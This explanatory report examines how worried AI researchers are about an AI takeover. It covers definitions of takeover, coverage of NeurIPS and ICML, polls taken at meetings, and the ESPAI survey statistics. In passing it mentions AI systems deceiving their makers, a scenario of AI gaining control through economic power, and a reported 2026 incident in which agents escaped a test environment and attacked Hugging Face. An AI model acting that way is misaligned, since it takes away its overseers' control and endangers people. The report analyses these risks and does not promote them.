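# How worried are AI researchers about an AI takeover, and does the evidence support them?

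## What do "AI takeover" and "a survey of AI researchers" mean?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. People who build and study AI disagree about how likely this is. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about it in a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The researchers' median estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something about as bad has stayed at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Reporters have also gone to the conferences and written about attendees who fear a takeover.

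News coverage tends to reduce the question to what "AI researchers" think about "doom", but both terms are ambiguous. "Doom" can mean any of several outcomes, some of which could happen without the others. An "AI researcher" can be a student with one conference paper, an engineer at a large AI company or someone who studies AI risk full-time.

### Takeover, disempowerment, extinction, catastrophe

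In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. The word "actively" excludes two other ways people could lose power because of AI. A small group of humans could use AI systems to seize power over everyone else. Or AI could spread into so many parts of life that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or steer, even if no system tried to take power. Bales counts both as disempowerment but not as takeover.

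Disempowerment can itself mean three things on Bales's account:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. (Power over someone isn't always illegitimate. A basketball coach has it over a team that has agreed to be coached.)
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and friends.
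- Disenfranchisement: humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Most writers on takeover have this one in mind.

Extinction means that no humans remain. It would presumably also mean disenfranchisement, since it would end human influence, but a disenfranchised humanity could survive for a long time. Bales thinks disenfranchisement could still make extinction more likely, because many important decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity continues, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard.

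Some hypothetical cases show how these outcomes differ. If AI systems ran the world's economies and armies and nobody could dislodge them, that would be a takeover, even if nobody died and people kept their homes and had enough to eat. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a virus that killed everyone, that would be extinction but not a takeover, since the model did what its user asked. If the same virus killed one person in five and the survivors rebuilt, that would be a catastrophe, but neither extinction nor a takeover. If a dictator ruled forever with the help of obedient AI systems, nearly everyone would have lost power, but it would not be an AI takeover because the dictator would hold that power.

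"Catastrophe" has no fixed meaning, so studies have to define it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, it meant an event that kills more than 10% of the population within five years. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, notes that it's unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been, which covers more than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects defining it simply as human extinction, partly because our species will inevitably die out at some point.

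The main surveys bundle several of these outcomes together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, in which respondents estimated the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording covers the terrorist's virus, and it may cover the permanent dictator, depending on whether the respondent thinks a species can lose power to one of its own members. So an answer of 10% isn't a 10% probability of takeover. A different random subset of respondents got a version that named the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which is much closer to a question about takeover.

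The informal term P(doom), for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, has the same problem. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) kills or disempowers everyone. It gives maybe 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Its P(doom) could therefore be reported as 2.6% or roughly 10%, depending on whether the second risk is counted. Headlines can add to the confusion. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, said on a podcast that there was maybe a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The headline of Al-Sibai's article about the interview, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gives only the top of the range and omits the possibility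 of survivors.

None of these outcomes requires robots. AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* describes a scenario in which AI systems outperform people at strategy and other valuable work, and one way they take control is by accumulating social and economic power. Software can already trade stocks and operate military drones, as Bales points out, and money is useful for almost any goal. A system with money could pay people to do whatever physical work it needed. Extinction doesn't require robots either, because a person in a laboratory could make the virus in the example above, willingly or because they were tricked. Robots could still affect how soon AI systems could do without people altogether, since power stations need maintenance. The AI systems don't need to be conscious either. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* compares the relevant sort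 of goal to that of a heat-seeking missile, which pursues its target without feeling anything.

### The four conferences

In computer science, conferences publish much of the research that journals would publish in other fields. Researchers submit full papers, reviewers accept perhaps a quarter of them, and the researchers present the accepted papers at the conference. Discussions of what AI researchers believe often mention four conferences. The attendance figures below come from the fact sheets of NeurIPS (2025), ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026). For AAAI, the earlier figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and the later one from *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (2026), by program chairs Jenkins and Taylor.

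| Conference | Field | Earlier attendance | Latest attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) | Machine learning and neighboring sciences | 3,852 (2015) | About 24,500 in San Diego (2025) |
| ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) | Machine learning and its applications | 2,429 (2017) | 20,456 in person (2026) |
| ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) | Deep learning | 1,950 (2018) | 9,954, of whom 7,054 in person (2026) |
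| AAAI (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) | AI of every kind | About 6,290 (2025) | More than 10,000 (2026) |

Attendance is hard to compare from year to year because some totals include people who watched online, who Stanford HAI warns are hard to count. Location also seems to make a large difference: ICLR drew 11,137 participants in Singapore in 2025 and fewer in Rio de Janeiro a year later. The long-run growth is still clear. NeurIPS was more than six times as large in 2025 as in 2015, so at least five out of six people at the 2025 meeting in San Diego cannot have been at the 2015 one. Anyone who compares the opinions of "the NeurIPS community" across a decade is therefore mostly comparing different people.

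### Who the respondents are

Many people at AI conferences are not authors, and many authors do not attend. ICML lists academic and industrial researchers, entrepreneurs, engineers, graduate students and postdocs among its participants, and sponsors have places too. For its 2026 meeting in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed one place per accepted paper in its core tracks and left the other co-authors to register with the general public. ICML (2026) does not require anyone to attend in person in order to publish. Jenkins and Taylor counted around 70,000 distinct people who submitted papers to AAAI in 2026, so even if every attendee had been an author, only about one author in seven could have been there. A reporter or pollster at a conference therefore reaches only some of the people attending and misses all the authors who stayed away.

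For ESPAI, Grace and colleagues instead surveyed people who had published, whether or not they had attended a conference. In 2022 they drew on NeurIPS and ICML and got 738 responses. In 2023 they added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI (another general AI conference) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and got 2,778. "A survey of AI researchers" most often refers to this group, whose members this report will call conference authors. They know how machine learning works, but few of them study how AI will affect the world, and Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

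Staff of the leading AI companies see new models before anyone else, and their money and careers depend on them. A survey of conference authors reaches these staff only if they publish, and it's hard to say how many do. Stanford HAI attributes 11.5% of all AI publications in 2024 to industry and 68.1% to universities, but the industry share at the top conferences may well be higher. Evidence of what company staff in particular believe has to come from interviews, open letters or polls inside the companies.

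Safety specialists are researchers who work mainly on reducing the risks of AI rather than making it more capable. Some of them publish at the same conferences, but they are a small part of any general sample, so anyone studying their views has to seek them out. They have probably spent more time on the question than anyone else, but many chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious, which makes their answers hard to interpret.

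Most forecasters come from outside AI. The best known are the superforecasters, whom researchers pick for their accuracy in earlier prediction contests. The 2022 tournament brought them together with experts on various threats to humanity. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organizer's summary, says superforecasters have been accurate over short time horizons, so it is unclear how well their skill carries over to questions about 2100.

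One person can belong to several of these groups. An AI company employee who presents a safety paper at NeurIPS could appear in a reporter's interviews, an ESPAI sample, a staff poll and a study of safety specialists.

### Median, mean and share above a threshold

Suppose that nine respondents give these probabilities for some disaster: 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80 percent.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Here it is the fifth of nine, which is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents, which is 147 / 9, or about 16%. Four of the nine respondents (44%) gave at least 10%. Their answers were 10, 15, 30 and 80, so only one of the nine thinks the disaster is more likely than not. From these same nine answers, a journalist could accurately write that the middle researcher sees a 5% chance of disaster, that researchers on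 average see a 16% chance, or that almost half see at least a 10% chance.

The mean is the most sensitive to extreme answers. If the most pessimistic respondent had said 20% instead of 80%, the mean would have dropped to just under 10%, and the other two figures would not have changed. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. But someone who trusted all nine respondents equally, and couldn't tell which was right, should use the mean, 16%, as their own estimate.

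A threshold share depends on where the threshold is and whether the share includes answers exactly at the threshold. In the example, 44% gave "at least 10%" but only 33% gave "more than 10%". The distinction matters because people often answer in round numbers. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same set of results. The choice of summary makes a big difference in real data too. On one of their 2023 questions, the median was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

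### Probability and worry

The probability a respondent gives also depends on what the question assumes and what period it covers. In one ESPAI question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2022 tournament asked about extinction by 2100. Someone might think that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving early enough to cause extinction by 2100, and a 10% chance of causing it by then if it does arrive that early. If we ignore weaker forms of AI, that person would answer 5% for 2100, but could answer 10% or more to a question that assumes HLMI will exist, without changing their mind.

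How much a person worries is separate from the probability they give, because it also depends on how bad the outcome would be, how soon it might come, whether anything can be done, and how anxious the person is in general. The respondent who said 1% might find even that chance of everyone dying intolerable and change careers over it, while the one who said 30% might worry little because they expect the disaster in the 22nd century. People who expect things to go well can also see a substantial probability of disaster. In the 2023 survey, nearly half of those who thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

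Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest. They point out that a respondent might call a scenario concerning because it is especially likely, especially disastrous or both, and that their data can't separate these. So the ranking doesn't imply that researchers consider deepfakes worse than extinction, or that they consider extinction negligible.

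Signatures on public statements are even harder to convert into probabilities. In 2023 many AI scientists and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the comparison persuaded him to sign, because he thought society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics. He adds that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

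## What have reporters and polls at AI conferences found?

In December 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported for *The Atlantic* from NeurIPS in San Diego. Landymore summarized the article for the news site Futurism in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* and wrote that many scientists at the conference clearly had AI doom on their minds. But Reisner's main point was that many AI developers were thinking about the technology's most tangible problems, while imagined problems dominated the public conversation, including among the most prominent developers.

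Reisner's example of a prominent developer was Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research that underlies today's chatbots. Bengio now runs an AI-safety nonprofit. He worried that AI systems might one day deceive their makers, and that whoever controls very powerful AI could use it to sway public opinion for political advantage. He estimated that the catastrophic harms were three to 20 years away. Reisner complained that Bengio did not mention the fake videos already affecting public debate, and said little about mental-health crises among chatbot users or the damage to the arts.

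This is weak evidence of how afraid the attendees were. Bengio had been giving public warnings for years, so his worry in San Diego is almost no evidence of what the other 24,000 people there thought. His second fear is also about people misusing AI, which wouldn't be an AI takeover even on a huge scale. The contrast between tangible and imagined problems is mostly about timing, and a harm that hasn't happened yet can still be likely.

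Reisner also attributed the grander fears to an AI culture he thought was obsessed with the idea that a computer is a mind. He pointed to reports in which Anthropic and OpenAI described chatbots as "unfaithful" and "dishonest". But "unfaithful" is a technical term here for written reasoning that leaves out what led to the chatbot's answer. Researchers can test for that without assuming that the chatbot has a mind.

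### How many attendees know what AGI stands for?

To support his contrast, Reisner noted that only two of the 5,630 papers in the poster sessions mentioned AGI in the title. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He also cited an informal poll of 115 researchers at the conference, in which more than a quarter did not know what "AGI" stood for.

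Other sources count the papers differently, perhaps because they cover different tracks. NeurIPS lists 5,290 posters on its fact sheet, and The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, gives 5,858 accepted papers. Two papers is well under a tenth of a percent of any of these totals. But titles are a poor guide to how worried researchers are. A paper on whether a model deceives its testers bears directly on takeover and doesn't need the term AGI, which many researchers associate with hype. A researcher who works on medical images can also be terrified of AI.

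Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher who writes online as nablatheta, almost certainly ran the poll. In *My hobby* (2026), Gao describes asking 115 people at NeurIPS 2025 what AGI stands for. The meeting, question and sample size match those in Reisner's article, although Reisner doesn't name the pollster and Gao doesn't mention the article.

This was Gao's second poll. He ran the first in late 2024, after he and some friends argued about how far the San Francisco Bay Area was a bubble and he claimed that half the people at NeurIPS wouldn't know what AGI is. He stopped people in the conference hall in Vancouver, asked whether they knew what the letters stood for, and asked those who said yes to tell him. Of 38 people, 24 (63%) got it right. Most of the others said no, but a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence" and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence".

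Some readers doubted this result because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had talked about AGI for years and published heavily at NeurIPS. They suggested that people might have been refusing to engage with a buzzword. Gao replied that he had asked what the letters stood for, not what AGI meant, and that the people who said no had seemed confused rather than dismissive. He left out two people who said yes but walked off before answering. Counting both as correct would raise the share to only 65%.

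So about 37% failed in 2024 and somewhat more than 25% in 2025. The first poll had only 38 people, so a gap of that size could easily be chance rather than a sign that the community is catching up. Gao also picked the people himself. He always had a companion with him, and noticed that people answered with quite different enthusiasm depending on who it was.

Even so, if the true figure is anywhere near a quarter, a good part of the crowd at the field's largest conference had probably not been following the argument about AI takeover, since nearly everyone who follows it has heard the term AGI. This suggests that many answers to a question about takeover would be first impressions. It doesn't show that those people would be unworried if someone explained the argument to them.

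A more formal survey had a similar result. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), only 16.2% of the 303 researchers surveyed saw developing intelligent systems as a goal of their research. Most of them would not describe their work as trying to build an artificial mind, though outsiders tend to assume that AI researchers are doing this and must have views on what happens if they succeed.

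### Tufekci's keynote and the other reports

One of the six invited speakers at NeurIPS 2025 also complained that researchers worry about the wrong things. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton sociologist and *New York Times* columnist, gave her talk, "Are We Having the Wrong AI Nightmares?", to nearly 10,000 people on December 2, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025).

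Tufekci argued that researchers were focusing too much on the risks of AGI, which may never exist and has no generally accepted definition, and too little on nearer problems such as chatbot addiction. An audience member objected that researchers already knew about those problems. According to Landymore, she replied that she did not really see such discussions and kept seeing people debate mass unemployment versus human extinction.

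Tufekci and Reisner agree that far-off dangers get too much attention, but they seem to disagree about who is at fault. Reisner thought many developers were focused on tangible problems, while Tufekci told an audience of developers that she didn't hear them talking about those problems. Both could be right if researchers work on one set of problems and argue in public about another. Neither counted anything that would settle the question, and at least one listener, who objected from the audience, had a different impression of the field.

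Other journalists who covered the same conference reported on other subjects. Heath (2025), who could not attend, asked engineers, researchers and founders what people were talking about in San Diego. The main themes were reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results), Google's recent success and parties that got out of hand. The Logic wrote about fears of a financial bubble. Hugo Larochelle, a member of the conference's board, told the outlet that NeurIPS wasn't the place to speculate about when a bubble might pop, because that was a question about markets, not science.

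Heath's sources did not mention fear of an AI takeover, but this is only weak evidence that few of them were worried. They probably would have mentioned it if it had been the main topic of conversation at the conference, but people sharing the week's gossip with a technology newsletter may not bring up their views on human extinction.

Coverage of ICML 2026, which met in Seoul in July, had even less to do with takeover:

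- Choi (2026), in *ICML disqualifies 497 papers over AI misuse*, reported that the organizers had thrown out 497 papers because people had used AI in peer review against the rules.
- A Chinese technology site covered the competition for recruits among Chinese companies, which ran from the exhibition stands to a river cruise, in 雷峰网's *ICML 2026现场直击* (2026).
- The trading firm IMC (2026) published an attendee's reflections, which did mention questions about safety and deception, alongside memorization and real-world consequences.
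- A Taiwanese financial news site listed the prizes in 鉅亨網's *ICML 2026開幕 擴散模型包攬大獎 DeepSeek成為焦點* (2026). The award for an outstanding position paper went to one arguing that researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors.

That last prize shows that interest in AI safety isn't the same as fear of AI. The winning paper treats alignment research as a danger in itself, because governments could use it to control what people read.

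NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on December 6, so reporters have not yet covered it. In its newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) previews 13 invited talks across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. Their topics range from reinforcement learning and AI for mathematics to the social, ethical and environmental effects of AI. The preview doesn't mention loss of control, though a talk on AI's social effects could include it.

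### Meetings where people do fear a takeover

The mood can be very different at smaller meetings such as The Curve, an annual gathering in Berkeley of AI researchers, lab executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) described a few hundred people who were chatty and warm on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" just underneath.

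One of the main topics was whether humans can keep control of AI. An AI lab leader said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had made them substantially more worried that the labs would lose control. A lab employee compared the moment to December 2019, just before most of the world heard of Covid.

These people are close to the most advanced systems, so their alarm is stronger evidence than that of a random attendee at a large conference. But The Curve is held to discuss what advanced AI will do to the world, so people who find that question silly have little reason to go. Pariser adds that he saw only a small part of the event and that his own interests shaped what he saw.

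The same selection can happen within one city in one week. The safety organization FAR.AI reports in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that it held a one-day meeting beside ICML in Seoul on July 6, 2026, for nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety groups. According to its event page, the meeting aimed to understand and reduce the potential risks from AGI. ICML itself was many times larger. A reporter who spent Monday at the workshop and one who spent Tuesday among the recruiters could come home with opposite stories, even though both had talked to AI researchers in Seoul.

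### Polls at meetings

Several people have polled participants at meetings to measure this concern. The table leaves out polls that asked only when advanced AI would arrive.

| Meeting | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, Oxford, 2008 | Participants from many fields | Chance that superintelligent AI causes human extinction before 2100 | Median 5% |
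| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Chance that the first AI to pass the Turing test turns out badly for humanity, depending on who builds it | Wide disagreement |
| Philosophy and Theory of AI, held in 2011 | 43 of 88 participants | Chance that the long-run effect of high-level AI is "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | Mean 18% |
| AGI-12 and AGI Impacts, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 participants | Same question | Mean 24% |
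| ICLR 2025 | 21 | P(doom) | Median 10%, mean 18.7% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 | Chance of human extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran the 2008 poll, published as *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The participants worked on various disasters, including nuclear war and pandemics, so it was not a poll of AI researchers. They still rated AI and molecular nanotechnology weapons as the most likely single causes of extinction, at 5% each, and gave a median of 19% for extinction from any cause. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the numbers with caution. For instance, they had dropped blank answers, and some people may have left a blank because they thought the probability was zero. If so, the published medians are too high.

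At AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build general AI, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people about a machine that could pass the Turing test by conversing like a human. The question was how likely the outcome would be to be "bad for humanity" if an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company built it. Respondents disagreed about both the size of the risk and which builder would be the most dangerous. "Bad for humanity" covers far more than takeover, and a respondent who feared the military version may have been thinking of how generals would use it.

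The most useful of these polls is the one Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, because they asked four groups the same question. Respondents had to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than HLMI in ESPAI. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

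Two of the groups were the conference audiences in the table. The others were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, of whom 26 replied, and 100 of the most cited authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. People who had gone to Oxford to discuss general AI and its impacts gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, and those who had gone to a conference on the philosophy of AI gave it 18%. The average was 8% among the most cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers.

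One group gave three or four times the probability that another did, though they answered the same question at about the same time. This is most likely because people who already take general AI and its dangers seriously are more inclined to travel to a conference about it. Response rates also ranged from about one in ten of the Greek members to almost two in three at Oxford, so some of the gap could come from differences in who replied. The Oxford audience wasn't necessarily wrong, and may have thought about the matter more than the highly cited authors had. But because of this selection, their 24% can't be taken as the view of AI researchers in general.

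The Summit on Existential Security is the extreme case, since its whole subject is threats to humanity's future. Its median of 25% is higher relative to the Müller and Bostrom groups than it looks, because the figures for those groups are means, which are probably above their medians. One critic objected that the organizers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos to read by some of the most central thinkers behind those ideas, and then polled them. If that is right, the poll mostly measured how much the members of an existing group agreed with each other.

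The summit's question also covered more than takeover. When asked where resources should go, the same attendees slightly favored priorities other than takeover by misaligned AI. This doesn't necessarily mean they thought takeover was unlikely, since they may have believed that it already gets enough money or that more money would do little good.

### Has anyone polled a general machine-learning conference?

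The ICLR figure in the table is the only one from a general machine-learning conference. It also comes from Gao, who asked 21 people for their P(doom) and reports the result in a footnote to his essay. The median of 10% is consistent with conference authors' answers in ESPAI, but the poll is far too small to confirm them. Gao reached about one in 530 of the more than 11,000 participants that year. Even if he had picked people at random, the median for the whole conference could plausibly lie anywhere between the sixth-lowest and sixth-highest of his 21 answers. The mean is even less reliable, since one extreme answer could move it by several points.

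It's also unclear what the respondents had in mind. Gao had set up a prediction market on Manifold, *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* Its rules counted only surveys that asked specifically about extinction caused by AI. If he followed them, the 10% excludes takeovers that people survive and includes extinctions in which a human used AI as a weapon.

The market is also evidence that sound surveys of AI researchers are scarce. Gao had promised to average all such surveys from 2025, weighted by sample size, and to consider running his own if there were none. In January 2026 he announced that he would settle the market on his 21 answers unless somebody showed him another survey within a few weeks. Traders with an interest in the result had apparently not produced one by then.

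A larger survey connected with AAAI in 2025 had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, but it did not ask for their P(doom). Van der Weij reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Some people who doubt that AGI is near will have a low P(doom) for that reason, but the survey did not measure how many. It also found that 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which could reflect worries about anything from biased hiring software to extinction.

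No published poll appears to have measured fear of an AI takeover in a representative sample of the people at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or AAAI. The NeurIPS organizers could easily run one, because they know how to reach the conference's registrants, who numbered about 26,000 in 2025. If they polled 400 registrants at random and nearly everyone replied, they could estimate the share who see at least a 10% chance of takeover to within about five percentage points, compared with about 21 points for a sample of 21 people.

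Until someone does this, the best figures for ordinary machine-learning researchers come from surveys of conference authors. They miss attendees who haven't published, but they have reached thousands of people who weren't chosen for an interest in AI risk.

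## What probabilities of catastrophe do conference authors give?

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked authors at the leading AI conferences how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About half of those who answered said 10% or more, and a quarter said 1% or less. In the previous round of the survey, most respondents thought advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly.

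This was the fourth round of ESPAI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents as 1,580, against 352 in the first round in 2016. (It also calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since 2,778 people had responded in 2023.)

### How the survey works

The organizers list the people who published at certain venues in a recent year, look up their email addresses and invite them. The 2016 and 2022 rounds both used NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 and 2024 rounds used the same six venues. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, is the fullest press account of the latest round. It reports that the organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or about 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

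Inviting people based on their publications avoids much of the self-selection found in polls at meetings about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll at a Harvard University event that used an adapted version of one of ESPAI's questions. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among ESPAI respondents in 2023, though the altered wording or two years of AI progress could explain some of the gap.

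In 2023, Grace and colleagues offered respondents $50 for completing the survey, which should have attracted some people with no strong feelings about the subject. Respondents don't have to defend their numbers. AI Impacts (2022) warned in its questionnaire that many questions involved substantial uncertainties, and asked people for their "current best guesses".

The organizers assign many of the questions at random, because the survey would take too long if everyone answered all of them. This also lets them compare different versions of a question, because if two random groups give different answers, the wording is a more likely cause than the kind of person in each group. But it means that only some of the respondents see certain questions. In 2022, 311 of the 738 respondents answered one of the two questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment.

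### The four questions

ESPAI has four questions about catastrophe:

- Extremely bad outcomes: respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".
- General: respondents give the probability of "future AI advances" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
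- Loss of control: the outcome is the same, but the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- Next 100 years: this is the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

The first question dates from 2016, the general and loss-of-control versions from 2022, and the 100-year version from 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the 2023 survey was asked the first question and one of the other three.

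Even the loss-of-control version of the question covers more than AI takeover, since people could fail to control a system that then does enormous damage without seizing power.

The table gives the results of all four rounds. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2022 figures from AI Impacts' reports, the 2023 figures from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures from Portfolio.

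| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes | 2016 | Up to 352 | 5% | – | – |
| Extremely bad outcomes | 2022 | Up to 738 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Extremely bad outcomes | 2023 | Up to 2,778 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| General | 2024 | Part of the 1,489 below | 10% | 18.3% | – |
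| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |
| Last three versions combined | 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

Two of the shares are ranges because they had to be inferred. Across the three versions of the extinction question in 2023, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control version, because the other two had medians of 5%, so no more than half of their answers could be 10% or higher. Their shares must therefore be between 41.2% and 50%.

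News reports have sometimes confused the median with the mean. IFLScience reported the 2023 median prediction of 5% as the mean. The mean on the general question was more than three times as high.

### The first three rounds

In 2016 the median probabilities for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Each person's answers had to add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 80% because the middle person can be different for each outcome. The five medians therefore don't describe any typical respondent's beliefs, and the 5% for extremely bad outcomes can't be read as such a respondent's share of 100%.

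In 2022 the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that 48% of respondents gave at least 10% and 25% gave zero, so only about a quarter gave an answer between zero and 10%. She also noted that another team had found a median of 2% on a similar but not identical question.

The 2023 round was the largest, and Grace and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, and between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that the finding is robust because all four questions got similar answers. It adds that anyone who sees a 5% chance within 100 years presumably sees at least that chance over all time.

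The argument about time is sound, but the answers agree less than the medians suggest. Mean answers to the same four questions ranged from 9% to 19.4%. The highest mean was for extinction through loss of control, which can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general because it is only one way that could happen. Respondents therefore can't have had a precise number in mind that they would have given however AI Impacts worded the question. Still, a large minority gave at least 10% on every version, so the broader claim that many conference authors see a serious chance of catastrophe doesn't depend on one wording.

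### The December 2024 round

The median answer to the general question in December 2024 was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. For the three extinction versions combined, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, and 26% gave 25% or more.

The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of respondents' answers at 1%, 10% and 25%. The least worried quarter therefore gave answers at least 25 times lower than the most worried quarter did. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is fair if the aim is to find a single number that a non-expert can adopt. But at least three-quarters of respondents agreed that the chance of extinction or disempowerment is 1% or more. Most people would not accept a 1% chance of dying to use a new technology, though some of these respondents may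 have been thinking of events centuries away.

The most worried quarter of respondents account for most of the mean. If those who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and those who answered from 10% up to 25% averaged 13%, the remaining 26% of respondents would have to average about 52% for the overall mean to be 18.2%. These group averages are guesses, but other plausible ones also suggest that a majority think catastrophe is unlikely and a sizeable group consider it about as likely as not.

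There are two reasons to doubt that this round captures what the whole field thinks now. According to Portfolio, the organizers think staff at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies have been publishing less at the six venues. The answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. Respondents couldn't have known about this in December 2024. It's unclear how much it would have changed their numbers, since some may have expected such incidents already.

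### Did the estimates double between 2023 and 2024?

The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% in October 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, an increase of about an eighth. The change in the median alone therefore doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried.

The two measures differ so much because people tend to answer in round numbers. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely but possible might say 5% or 10%, but will rarely say 7%, so the median is unlikely to fall between 5% and 10%. Suppose that 49 of 100 researchers say 10% or more and the other 51 say 5% or less, many of them exactly 5%. The median is 5%. If two people move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by a tenth of a percentage point.

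The real data are close to this example. In 2024, 51% of 1,489 answers (about 759) were 10% or more. If roughly 15 of those people had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have fallen below 10%, probably to 5%. Every median in the table above is also exactly 5% or 10%, which would be unlikely if people spread their answers evenly.

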